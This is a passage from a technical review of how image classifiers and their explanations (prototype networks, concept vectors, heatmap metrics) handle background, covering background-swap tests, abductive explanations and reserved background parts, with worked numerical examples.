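Background Overlap can depend heavily on the 5% threshold. In the earlier photograph of 10,000 pixels, the strongest 200 pixels might all lie on the bird's head, with weaker relevance spread over the leaves. Keeping the top 2% would then give an overlap of zero, while the top 5% would give 60% and the top 10% could give 70% or more. Because the result can vary this much for the same prototype in the same photograph, a comparison of models should report results at several thresholds.

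An average also doesn't show how many prototypes lie on the background. If a model has five prototypes that each lie 60% on leaves, the average is 60%. A second model with three prototypes entirely on leaves and two entirely on the bird has the same average. A developer would want to inspect the second model's three background prototypes, but the first model may have nothing to remove. Xu-Darme and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the patches that missed the bird.

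The count also depends on the quality of the heatmaps. When the researchers added noise outside the region that PRP highlighted, they found its heatmaps most reliable for PIP-Net and less reliable for ProtoPool, the model with the highest Background Overlap. They also ran PIP-Net on a 7 × 7 grid instead of its usual 28 × 28 to keep the comparison uniform. Each cell then covers 16 times the area, which makes it harder to separate a bird's edge from the leaves beside it.

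Measuring this overlap requires a foreground mask for every image. Of the four datasets, only CUB has them, so the study reports overlap only for birds. This is unfortunate for NICO, which the researchers chose to test whether models focus on the animal when the background changes. They divided its images by colour so that the training and test backgrounds would differ. PIP-Net highlighted a lot of background in the NICO examples, yet it had the highest accuracy, 91.4% compared with about 90% for the others. This suggests that highlighted background need not do much harm, although dividing images by colour does not guarantee that the test backgrounds were new.

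The researchers selected the five prototypes by how strongly they matched, not by how much they contributed to the class score. A sky prototype with zero weight for the predicted class would therefore still raise the Background Overlap.

### Whether the decision needs the part

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) look for a set of facts about the prototypes that guarantees the prediction, meaning that any image for which the same facts hold must get the same class. They call this set an abductive latent explanation, where "latent" refers to the network's internal vectors rather than pixels.

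They illustrate the idea with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The activation is the prototype's best match in the image, and the last two columns give the prototype's weight for each class.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
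| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for the emperor and 115 for the royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation in the style of ProtoPNet might show only the strongest prototype, the royal's beak. This implies that no other activation is above 8, but that doesn't guarantee the prediction. If the emperor's beak had an activation of 6 and its neck patch 7, the explanation would still hold, but the scores would be 137 for the emperor and 115 for the royal.

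To find a sufficient set, the software adds prototypes in order of activation and checks the worst case after each addition. Suppose the set contains the royal's beak at 8 and the neck patch at 3. The other three activations can then be anywhere between 0 and 3. The worst case for the royal is an emperor's beak at 3, a back and belly at 3 and no crest. The royal still wins, 95 to 81, so the two prototypes are sufficient. The neck patch belongs in the explanation, although it is evidence for the emperor, because its low activation caps the remaining ones.

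With many classes, the check has to succeed against every competitor. If $c$ is the predicted class, $k$ is a competitor and $w_{jc}$ is the weight of prototype $j$ for class $c$, the condition, leaving out any constants in the last layer, is

$$\min_{a}\ \sum_j (w_{jc}-w_{jk})\,a_j\ \ge 0\qquad\text{for every }k\ne c$$

The minimum is taken over all activations that the explanation allows. Because the sum is linear, the minimum occurs when each prototype that favours $c$ has its lowest allowed activation and each one that favours $k$ has its highest.

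Soria and colleagues found that the ten strongest prototypes were usually not enough to guarantee the predicted class. For ProtoPNet on CUB, a sufficient set contained 239 prototypes on average, with 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones. The average was 25 on Cars and 8.8 on MNIST, the only dataset where it was below ten. They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading, because another image could fit the same explanation and be assigned a different class.

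Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other models in *Beyond L2*. On CUB, the average set had 314 prototypes for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool and 18 for PIP-Net. They attribute PIP-Net's small sets to its weights, which are mostly zero and never negative. ProtoPool's 67 is less impressive than it looks because it is about 30% of all the model's prototypes.

These experiments measured the size of the explanations and the time needed to compute them, but not whether their prototypes showed background. The same arithmetic can show whether a prediction depends on a background prototype. Suppose the fourth prototype in the penguin example showed pebbles behind royal penguins instead of a beak. It contributes 10 × 8 = 80 points to the royal's score and nothing to the emperor's, while the royal leads by only 68. Without the pebbles, the emperor would win by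 47 to 35, so every sufficient set of activations must include them. If the pebbles were the fifth prototype, they would contribute only 30 points, and the royal would win without them.

Several background prototypes may matter only together. If three near-copies of a sea prototype each add 30 points to a lead of 68, the prediction survives the loss of any two but not of all three. A developer should therefore test the background prototypes as a group. If $B$ is the group, $h_c$ and $h_k$ are the class scores, and $a_{\min}$ is the lowest possible activation, then removing the group lets class $k$ overtake $c$ when

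$$\sum_{b\in B}(w_{bc}-w_{bk})(a_b-a_{\min})>h_c-h_k$$

This is a better test than looking for the background prototype in a list of sufficient ones. The software adds prototypes by activation, so a prototype that strongly matches the sky enters the list early even if its weights are zero. With PIP-Net, one method in the 2026 paper starts from every prototype with a positive weight for the predicted class, which includes background prototypes whether or not they are needed for the decision.

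A background prototype can also appear in an explanation because it rules something out, as the blank paper above a handwritten 4 rules out a 9. In another version of the method, the explanation lists distances between individual cells and prototypes. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so a cell's distance from one prototype limits its distance from the others. If a cell is 1 away from a sky prototype, and the sky prototype is 5 away from a wing prototype, the cell must be between 4 and 6 away from the wing prototype. With ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to the wing prototype is then at most 0.06. The sky prototype may be in the explanation only to establish that the cell contains no wing.

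For the birds that ProtoPNet misclassified, explanations of this kind included all 98,000 pairs of cells and prototypes. Soria and colleagues admit that nobody could read such a list, but they see its length as a finding about the networks rather than a defect of the method.

The guarantee also covers only activations. It can establish that the decision needs a certain prototype, but not that the prototype responds to pebbles. In practice, it is not always possible to lower one activation alone. Painting over the pebbles could also change how well the other prototypes match, and only testing the classifier on the edited photograph would show the combined effect.

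## Replacing the background to see what a learned concept responds to

Bontempelli and colleagues pasted birds onto other species' backgrounds to find out where a classifier relied on shortcuts. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, applied a similar test to concept vectors. Researchers fit such a vector to a trained network so that it responds to something a person has named, such as a sheep or a bottle. Like a prototype, the vector produces a map over the image and can also respond to background. An older test of whole classifiers helps interpret the results because it separates the effect of the new background from the effect of cutting and pasting.

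### Eight versions of the same photographs

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They called the dataset ImageNet-9 and made seven altered versions of it. The table shows how accurately a ResNet-50 classified each version after training on a larger set of unaltered photographs from the same classes. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

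| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-B | black box | unchanged | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | covered with a repeated strip of background | unchanged | 43.6% |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class | 75.6% |
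| Mixed-Next | unchanged | always from the next class on the list | 71.2% |

The three versions without an object measure how informative the background is by itself, but a black box still shows the object's size, and a silhouette also shows its shape. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained only on objects against black had no backgrounds to learn from, yet it scored about 23% on the images with a box or a repeated strip.

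Only-FG does the reverse and isolates the object on a black background, although such backgrounds are unusual. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) also isolates objects, but on black, white and random-noise backgrounds, which helps show whether a result depends on the background being black.

In Mixed-Rand the background gives no information about the object's class, and in Mixed-Next it consistently indicates a wrong class. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's.

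Training on Mixed-Rand largely removed this dependence on the background. In a comparison on the smaller training set, accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 53.6% to 71.5%, but accuracy on the original photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%, because the network relied less on backgrounds, which often indicate the correct class.

### What pasting does by itself

A pasted object may have rough edges and the wrong lighting, and the network has never seen such images in training. It could fail on them without having relied on the original background at all. Mixed-Same is the control for this, because its images are also pasted but keep a background that suits the class. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance on the background by the difference between two pasted versions:

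$$\text{background gap}=\text{accuracy on Mixed-Same}-\text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

For the ResNet-50 in the table, accuracy drops by 6.4 points from the original photographs to Mixed-Same and by another 14.3 points from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. Comparing only the originals with Mixed-Rand, a drop of 20.7 points, would overstate the network's reliance on the class of background by almost half.

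The control is good but imperfect. A fish pasted into different water blends in better than a fish pasted onto a road, so the edges may be more conspicuous in Mixed-Rand, which would inflate the gap. Traces of the original background around the cut-out shrink the gap because they still provide evidence for the right class. The classes are also broad, so an albatross pasted into a forest counts as a bird on a bird background, and any effect of removing the sea would be attributed to pasting. A test of a bird species classifier should use control backgrounds from the same species.

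Classifiers can react to an image because it looks unnatural. *DECAF* (You, 2026) tested 72 classifiers on pairs of ImageNet-9 images with the same object and different backgrounds. Each pair started from a common blurred image and gradually became clear, while the difference between the two images' scores was recorded. Revealing the images region by region, rather than sharpening all regions together, increased the total response by nearly 80%, even though the finished images were identical. The part of the response that agreed with the final difference barely changed. In pairs with almost no final difference, responses grew more than fourfold.

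So a partly revealed image can produce a large response that has little to do with the complete photograph. This is a reason to compare two complete images, as Xiao and colleagues do, and another reason to be cautious with deletion tests.

In 2020, the background gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps. It has not disappeared since. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports results for three image encoders trained on pictures with captions, each with a simple classifier fitted on top:

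| Training method of the encoder | Drop from Original to Mixed-Same | Drop from Original to Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 6.6 | 18.7 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 7.0 | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 6.0 | 17.2 | 11.3 |

The researchers fitted the classifiers on original photographs, where the background helps predict the class. The gap therefore reflects both what the encoder represents and what the classifier learned to use. Concept vectors have the same problem because they are also simple classifiers on top of a fixed network.

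### Fitting a vector to a named concept

To fit a vector for "sheep", Schwalbe and colleagues start with photographs in which someone has outlined the sheep. They leave the network unchanged and take the grid of cell vectors from one of its layers. After they scale the outline and the grid to the same size, each cell $i$ has a vector $z_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 on the sheep and 0 elsewhere. They then adjust a single vector $v$ until it separates the two kinds of cell. Leaving out any constant term, the calculation is

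$$m_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v\cdot z_i}},\qquad L(v)=-\sum_i\big[\alpha\,y_i\log m_i+(1-\alpha)(1-y_i)\log(1-m_i)\big]$$

The loss $L$ is small if $m_i$ is close to 1 on the sheep and close to 0 elsewhere. The weight $\alpha$ compensates for the unequal numbers of cells on and off the sheep. For a new photograph, the values of $m_i$ form a map of where the concept appears, which the software enlarges into a heatmap.

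The vector typically has no more than 500 numbers, and one image supplies at least 256 cells, so a few dozen outlined images are enough to fit it. Schwalbe and colleagues used two versions of the method: Net2Vec, which fits one vector to all the images together, and another that fits a separate vector to each image and averages the vectors.

Unlike a prototype, a concept vector plays no part in the network's classifications. A vector that responds to grass shows that the layer contains information about grass and that this information was useful in the fitting procedure. The network's decisions may or may not depend on it.

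The background can influence the vector in two ways. First, the vector only has to separate sheep from whatever else is in the training photographs. If that is mostly grass, responding to anything that isn't grass would work quite well, and the vector might then respond to asphalt. Second, a cell on the sheep can have grass in its receptive field, so the vector might respond only to wool with grass around it, in which case it would miss a sheep on a road.

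### Moving the objects to other scenes

The test covered 20 concepts from the Pascal VOC dataset and 50 from ImageNetS50. These were whole objects rather than parts such as wheels or heads, although the method would work for parts too. Schwalbe and colleagues fitted vectors at an early, a middle and a late layer of seven networks: three convolutional classifiers (VGG16, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0), two transformer classifiers (ViT-B-16 and Swin-T) and two object detectors (YOLOv5s and DETR). None of these networks was new by 2025, and the researchers leave newer detectors to future work.

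They cut the objects out of test photographs and pasted them onto scenes from ten groups, including fields, roads, snow and rooms full of machinery. They measured how well the map matched the object's outline with intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. In late layers, the average IoU was only 0.45 for Net2Vec and 0.48 for the averaged vectors, so the maps were rough to begin with.

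The table shows how much the IoU changed on particular backgrounds, as a percentage of the IoU on arbitrary pasted backgrounds. The figures are averages over the seven networks for Net2Vec vectors from late layers.

| Concept | Field | Indoors | Machinery | Botanical garden | Road | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | +8.8 | −19.1 | −17.9 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +14.7 |
| Sheep | +7.0 | −7.4 | −10.4 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +17.5 |
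| Cat | −1.9 | +8.4 | −0.3 | −2.5 | +2.1 | +10.6 |
| Car | +10.9 | −17.8 | −27.5 | +1.8 | −6.8 | −6.2 |
| Train | +14.8 | −22.8 | −32.5 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +12.2 |
| Potted plant | +0.8 | +2.0 | −10.7 | −16.5 | +2.4 | −0.4 |

These are relative changes. If the IoU for cows were 0.45, it would fall to about 0.37 among machinery. Machinery lowered the IoU by an average of 18% over all 20 Pascal VOC concepts, which Schwalbe and colleagues think may be due to its rich texture. Some of the other differences match where the objects usually appear, as cats do better indoors and cows do much worse there.

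Schwalbe and colleagues' own figures offer little support for their greatest worry, road backgrounds, or for their main example of a dangerous bias, wild animals on roads. Roads lowered the IoU of the Pascal VOC concepts by about 2% on average. For every mammal in both datasets, the change was below 3% in either direction with both versions of the method. The larger drops on roads were for boats (10.9%) and, surprisingly, street signs (9.7%). IoU for animals dropped much more on indoor and machinery backgrounds.

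The result for potted plants points to another problem. A botanical garden is full of plants, but the test counts only the pasted one as correct. If the vector also responds to the plants in the new background, its score drops even though the response is correct. Schwalbe and colleagues tried to prevent this by discarding backgrounds in which a separate classifier ranked the concept among its top five predictions. They acknowledge that the filter makes mistakes and mention that most indoor scenes contain a chair. Without the filter, the trends were the same, but the IoU was lower.

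Even with perfect labels, a lower IoU would not show how the background interferes, because two different errors can lower it by the same amount. Suppose an object covers 100 cells, and the map marks 80 of them plus 20 cells outside, for an IoU of 80/120 = 0.67. On a new background, the map might mark only 60 of the object's cells and 20 outside, for an IoU of 60/120 = 0.5. The vector then misses more of the object, perhaps because the object's usual surroundings are gone. Or the map might still mark 80 of the object's cells but also mark 60 outside, which gives 80/160 = 0.5. In that case, the vector responds to parts of the new background as it does to the object.

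Schwalbe and colleagues suspect that the vectors use familiar backgrounds as extra evidence for the concept. That explanation fits the first case better, but the high error on machinery could easily come from the second. Reporting the missed cells and the falsely marked cells separately would show which case is responsible.

Their choice of baseline partly answers the objection to pasting, since the photographs on arbitrary backgrounds are pasted too. This was sensible because pasting did not affect all concepts the same way. Twelve of the 20 Pascal VOC concepts had a higher IoU in the original photographs than on arbitrary backgrounds, while seven had a lower one, including bottles (18.1% lower) and chairs (17.0% lower). Those seven may have scored lower in the originals because objects are harder to find in a cluttered scene.

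Schwalbe and colleagues also argue that pasted images need to look realistic only locally, because the vector scores one cell at a time. But a cell's receptive field can extend far beyond the cell, which weakens this argument. It would be useful to also test backgrounds taken from other images of the same class. If sheep kept their IoU when pasted into the fences and meadows of other sheep images, but lost it in random scenes, the loss would probably be due to the missing usual surroundings.

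The same control would work for a prototype in a part-based classifier. One would record the prototype's best match score in the original photograph, then with the subject pasted onto another background from the same species, and then onto a background from a random species. The change from the original to the same-species background estimates the effect of pasting, and the further change with the random-species background estimates how much the prototype relies on the species' habitat. Like the grey patches in the digit example, this tests what the prototype responds to without relying on which areas a heatmap highlights.

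### What fitting on random backgrounds repairs

Schwalbe and colleagues then fitted new vectors to objects on random backgrounds, using ordinary scenes, patchworks of several scenes, and scenes from an image generator. If a weakness disappears with the new vectors, it came from the photographs used to fit the original ones. If it remains, they take this as a sign that the network itself may represent the concept in a biased way.

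The new vectors were better at finding objects on unfamiliar backgrounds and little or no worse on the original photographs. The improvement was clearest in early layers. The concepts that improved most included cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people, which suggests that their original vectors had encoded something about the objects' usual surroundings.

One new background per training image was enough for the repair, and increasing the number to 32 brought no further gain. The patchwork, which puts several scenes into each image, was not clearly better than a single scene.

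The causes of the remaining weaknesses are harder to identify. Machinery may be difficult because of its texture, regardless of what the network learned about the concept, and a single vector may be too simple to separate some objects from their surroundings. A remaining drop is a reason to examine the network, but it doesn't prove that the network's decisions are biased. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether their findings could be used to make the networks fail.

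The directions of the old and new vectors also differed considerably, but this is weaker evidence of background bias than the change in IoU. Vectors fitted to different kinds of random background differed from each other too, and the comparison had no baseline for how much vectors would differ between repeated fits on the same kind of data. Several directions can separate the same cells about equally well.

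Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, offer a way to follow the background through the network itself. They run a photograph $x$ and a version $x'$ with the background cue removed through the same classifier. At layer $l$, they replace the background cells from the first run with those from the second, let the network finish and record the score $\tilde z_l$ for the predicted class. If $z(x)$ and $z(x')$ are the scores of the two unmodified runs, the measure is

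$$W_l=\frac{z(x)-\tilde z_l}{z(x)-z(x')}$$

A $W_l$ of 1 means that replacing the cells has the same effect as changing the photograph, and 0 means it has no effect. Wang and Lu report that the influence of a cue first spreads to other cells while $W_l$ remains high. Deeper in the network, $W_l$ falls and stays low, which means that replacing the background's original cells no longer removes its effect.

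This would help explain how a vector can respond to the background even in cells that lie on the object. It also means blanking out the background cells in a late layer is no substitute for changing the photograph.

### A test set in which the background gives no clue

When a heatmap of a bird photograph highlights the branches, either the model used them or the heatmap is wrong. Swapping the background after training helps to determine which. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a dataset where learning the background does not help a model.

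Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, which makes six classes. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and lie on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds for all six classes come from the same collection, so no scene is more likely to occur with one class than another. The test images use different scenes from the training images, so memorising backgrounds doesn't help either. The four networks in the study still classified about 99% of the test images correctly.

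With the shortcut ruled out, Domeniconi and colleagues can treat the shape's position as the correct answer and count heatmap colour on the background as an error.

They used the dataset to test several measures of heatmap quality that don't require a known correct answer. One popular measure, Average Drop, shows the network only the highlighted parts of the image and records how much confidence it loses, so a heatmap that highlights everything gets a perfect score. Of the measures they compared, Average Drop agreed least with the dataset's known answers. A deletion test called ROAD agreed more closely, and their own measure, ARCC, agreed most closely. ARCC combines ROAD with rewards for stable and compact heatmaps. On a second synthetic dataset, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

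ARCC rewards compact heatmaps, which suits a dataset with small shapes. If a model uses a wide stretch of sea, a faithful heatmap has to be large, and that would lower its ARCC score. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes.

They also go too far in saying that any background in the heatmap is definitely an error. Although the scenery provides no shortcut to the class, it can show what is missing. A filled circle and an empty one differ only inside the outline, where the empty circle shows the scene behind it. A network can reasonably use that background to detect missing paint.

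An earlier dataset has the same difficulty. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated simple pictures of cells on three types of background, together with reference heatmaps that give distinguishing features a higher value than the rest of the cell. One class is a plain round cell, and another has a bar across the middle. For the plain cell, the reference heatmap gives the border the high value and the interior the low one. But the missing bar distinguishes the plain cell from the barred one, so a network could classify the plain cell correctly by checking its middle, and a heatmap that accurately showed this would score badly.

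## Giving the background a part of its own

PIP-Net has to match even empty sky to one of its parts, and any of those parts can count towards a class. Some models therefore reserve one or more parts for the background and keep them separate from the evidence for the classes. A digit network can also learn a component for blank paper, but that component has no label. Reserved parts are labelled as background, so the software can show a user which regions the model assigned to them. The training labels still don't show where the background is.

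### How ComFe divides an image

*ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) builds such a classifier on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and computes a vector for each one, and every other patch can influence that vector. ComFe leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains only the layers that interpret its vectors.

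The first step groups the hundreds of patches into five regions. A small network called the clustering head computes five new vectors, the component features, from all the patch vectors. It does this separately for each image, but each component feature tends to describe the same kind of region across images. On CUB, the first matches the bird's head, the second its wings and tail, and the third its body, while the last two always match background.

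ComFe then compares the component features with class prototypes, which it learned from the whole training set. Each class has three prototypes, and the background has as many as all the classes combined. CUB therefore has 600 prototypes for species and 600 for background, and ImageNet has 3,000 of each.

Let $z_i$ be the vector of patch $i$, $u_j$ a component feature and $q_l$ a class prototype. If $Q_c$ is the set of prototypes for class $c$, where "background" is one of the classes, the calculation is, apart from a small smoothing term,

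$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\cos(z_i,u_j)/0.1}}{\sum_{j'}e^{\cos(z_i,u_{j'})/0.1}},\qquad B_{jc}=\sum_{l\in Q_c}\frac{e^{\cos(u_j,q_l)/0.02}}{\sum_{l'}e^{\cos(u_j,q_{l'})/0.02}},\qquad h_c(i)=\sum_{j=1}^{5}A_{ij}B_{jc}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the share of the patch that belongs to component feature $j$, and $B_{jc}$ is the share of that feature that belongs to class $c$. The values $h_c(i)$ form the class heatmap, and the highest value is the class score.

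Dividing by 0.02 in the second step turns small differences in cosine into large differences in share. If a component feature has a cosine of 0.8 with a cardinal prototype and 0.7 with a background prototype, the cardinal prototype's share is about 148 times as large.

Suppose one component feature covers a cardinal's wing and belongs 95% to the cardinal and 5% to the background. Another covers the sky and belongs 1% to the cardinal and 99% to the background. A patch that is 90% wing and 10% sky gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.86 for the cardinal. A patch that is 5% wing and 95% sky gets 0.06 for the cardinal and 0.94 for the background. If 0.86 and 0.94 are the highest cardinal and background values in the image, they are the image's scores.

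The values for a single patch add up to 1 across all the classes and the background. The background prototypes therefore influence the class scores, since any share of a patch assigned to them can't go to the cardinal.

### One background patch is enough

For training, Mannix and colleagues add the label "background" to every image. A photograph of a cardinal then has two correct labels, and the network answers a separate yes-or-no question for each of CUB's 200 species and for the background. With $y_c=1$ for the correct labels and 0 for the others, the two main terms of the loss are, up to a constant,

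$$L_{\mathrm{discrim}}=-\sum_c\Big[y_c\log\max_i h_c(i)+(1-y_c)\log\big(1-\max_i h_c(i)\big)\Big],\qquad L_{\mathrm{cluster}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{\cos(z_i,u_j)/0.1}$$

The clustering term rewards component features that lie close to the patches they represent. Three auxiliary terms apply the class labels directly to the component features, penalise duplicate vectors, and encourage the same grouping when the image's colours change.

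The classification term uses only the highest value for each label, so it needs just one patch of cardinal and one patch of background. As long as those two values stay the same, dividing the remaining patches differently between the two labels doesn't change the term. The cardinal's heatmap could therefore cover a single wing patch or nearly the whole photograph.

Most of the pressure to separate background from class evidence comes from the other images in the training set. If leaves counted as evidence for the cardinal, every other species photographed among leaves would also get a high cardinal score, which the loss would penalise. The loss doesn't penalise counting leaves as background. The background prototypes should therefore learn whatever many classes have in common, which is not necessarily the surroundings. As with ProtoPNet's pruning, sea that appears behind only one species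 can remain evidence for that species.

This would explain two odd results. On CUB, one background prototype matches the heads of birds from different species, so the class heatmap leaves the head dark. In car photographs, two background prototypes match the roofs and upper cabins of certain types of car. Mannix and colleagues call such regions "non-informative", which is more accurate than "background".

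ComFe also made the opposite error on Food-101, a dataset of photographs of dishes. With some random starting values, it learned to classify the images accurately from the regions around the food. Across Food-101 and a dataset of pets, models that highlighted more of the subject tended to be more accurate, but a single training run may not produce one.

The patch vectors may partly cause both errors. Mannix and colleagues clustered all the patches from two photographs, one of churros and one of a burger, each on a white plate. The surfaces under the plates fell into the same cluster, but the plates did not. The vector of a plate patch evidently contains information about the food beside it. A classifier could therefore identify a burger from the plate, or a bird from body patches that contain information about its head. In the first case, the heatmap would highlight the plate, and a user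 would wrongly conclude that its shape or colour had mattered.

The larger version of DINOv2 also produced some bad heatmaps, in which the highlighted patches could be scattered and miss the object. A variant with registers, extra vectors where the transformer can store information instead of using the image patches, largely fixed this and raised accuracy on CUB from 89.2% to 90.0%. Mannix and colleagues found no images where ComFe with this variant missed the relevant features, but they checked by eye and did not measure overlap with the objects' outlines.

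In a few photographs of pets, removing regions that ComFe had not marked as important left its output similar. Removing the important regions made it output only background. An ordinary classifier cannot produce this useful result because it has to choose one of the classes.

### What the background prototypes add to accuracy

The table compares ComFe with a linear classifier, the usual way to classify images with an unchanged DINOv2. Both use the small version of DINOv2. ImageNet-V2 contains new and harder photographs, Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that older networks often misclassify.

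| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 81.1% | 70.9% | 41.2% | 37.5% | 18.9% |
| ComFe without background prototypes | 82.6% | 73.0% | 44.4% | 41.6% | 24.0% |
| ComFe | 83.0% | 73.4% | 45.3% | 42.1% | 26.4% |

ComFe achieved most of the improvement without the background prototypes. They added half a point or less on three of the test sets, 0.9 points on Sketch and 2.4 on ImageNet-A. The linear classifier uses only the transformer's summary of the whole image, and earlier research had found that also using the patches improves accuracy. None of these test sets changes the background alone, so the results don't show whether ComFe depends less on the background.

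On finer-grained data, ComFe did much better than the linear classifier for cars (91.1% compared with 81.6%) and somewhat better for aircraft (77.5% and 74.0%). It did slightly worse for birds (87.6% and 88.1%) and pets (94.6% and 95.1%). The result for birds is higher than PIP-Net's 84.3%, but the linear classifier also beats PIP-Net, so the improvement probably comes from DINOv2. ComFe's practical advantage is that it needs little compute to train. Even with the large version of DINOv2, training on CUB takes half an hour on one graphics processor. *An interpretable approach to automating the assessment of biofouling in video footage* (2025) has since applied ComFe to underwater video.

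### A short list of parts plus one

ComFe has hundreds or thousands of background prototypes. *PDiscoNet* (van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) uses only one, alongside $K$ parts that all classes share. Its experiments on birds used 4, 8 and 16 parts, few enough for a person to look at and name each one.

Each cell of the network's final grid divides its attention among the $K+1$ parts according to its distance from their vectors:

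$$a^k_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert z_i-p^k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+1}e^{-\lVert z_i-p^l\rVert^2}},\qquad v^k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} a^k_i z_i,\qquad s=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}W(m_k\odot v^k)$$

A cell at a squared distance of 1 from the head part and 3 from the background part, and far from the other parts, gives 88% of its attention to the head and 12% to the background. For each part, the network then averages the cell vectors, weighted by attention, to get $v^k$. It multiplies this by a learned vector $m_k$ that identifies the part, and applies the same classifier $W$ to every part. The class scores $s$ are the average over the $K$ object parts, so the background part affects them only indirectly, by taking attention from cells and so making the object parts' vectors smaller.

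A separate background part suits birds better than handwritten digits. The network would assign the blank paper above a 4 to the background part and leave it out of the score. A missing top stroke would have a vector close to zero and add almost nothing to any class's score. The network would then have to separate a 4 from a 9 by the strokes that are present.

Four additional losses shape the parts. They reward parts that

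- form a compact region,
- differ from one another,
- move with the image when it is shifted, rotated or scaled,
- appear somewhere in each batch of training images.

Training also switches off parts at random so that the classifier can't rely on one part alone. The compactness loss does the most to separate object from background. It penalizes each of the $K$ object parts for spreading widely over the image, but it doesn't apply to the background part. A band of sky across the photograph therefore adds a large penalty if it is assigned to an object part and none if it is assigned to the background.

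However, compactness is a poor assumption for branching stems or a plant with several flowers. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, replaced it with a loss on total variation, which penalises the length of a part's boundary and allows it any size. This makes large areas of sky affordable as object parts. They added a loss that requires some background in every image, preferably near the border:

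$$L_{\mathrm{bg}}=-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log\max_{i,j}\,m_{ij}\,\bar a^{K+1}_{ij}(x_b),\qquad m_{ij}=2\Big(\frac{i-1}{H-1}-\frac12\Big)^2+2\Big(\frac{j-1}{W-1}-\frac12\Big)^2$$

Here $\bar a^{K+1}_{ij}$ is the background part's attention in row $i$ and column $j$ of the $H\times W$ grid, averaged over a few neighbouring cells, and $B$ is the number of images in the batch. The weight $m_{ij}$ is 0 at the centre of the image, 0.5 in the middle of an edge and 1 in a corner. An attention of 0.95 in one corner brings an image's loss down to 0.05 whatever the attention elsewhere, so a small piece of background is enough to make the loss low, as in ComFe.

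Even so, the loss makes a clear difference. When Aniraj and colleagues trained a 16-part bird classifier without the loss, the background part stayed inactive and one of the object parts captured the background instead. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.6%. Reserving a part for the background is therefore not enough unless training also encourages the model to use it.

PDiscoFormer also leaves the background's vector out of the class score. But judging by the formula, it first normalises all $K+1$ vectors together, so the background can still affect the scale of the others.

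### How well the parts fit

Normalised mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) measure how consistently each learned part falls on the same body part across the test images. Both reach 100% for a perfect match. On CUB they use points that people marked on the birds, so a wing part that spilled over into the sky would lower the scores little or not at all. A dataset of flowers tests this more directly because it comes with foreground masks. The table compares these masks with the combined area of the object parts. It uses 16 parts for birds and 8 for flowers.

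| Model and feature extractor | Birds: NMI | Birds: ARI | Birds: accuracy | Flowers: IoU | Flowers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoNet, ResNet101 | 56.9% | 38.1% | 87.5% | 49.1% | 81.0% |
| PDiscoNet, DINOv2 | 68.6% | 43.4% | 84.0% | 13.2% | 97.4% |
| PDiscoFormer, ResNet101 | 35.6% | 17.6% | 83.8% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| PDiscoFormer, DINOv2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | 88.7% | 69.6% | 99.6% |

PDiscoFormer with DINOv2 had the best parts and the best accuracy on both datasets. With ResNet101, an ordinary convolutional network, its training collapsed on the flowers. The IoU there was zero, which means that the background part had absorbed nearly every petal.

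PDiscoNet with DINOv2 is the more worrying case because the problem doesn't show in its accuracy. It classified 97.4% of the flowers correctly, although its object parts matched the flowers very poorly. With four parts, the IoU was only 2.0%, yet accuracy was still 95.5%. The network may have recognized the flowers from small pieces of petal, or the vectors of cells outside the flower may have carried information about it. In either case, the background part in these pictures is a bad guide to where the evidence came from.

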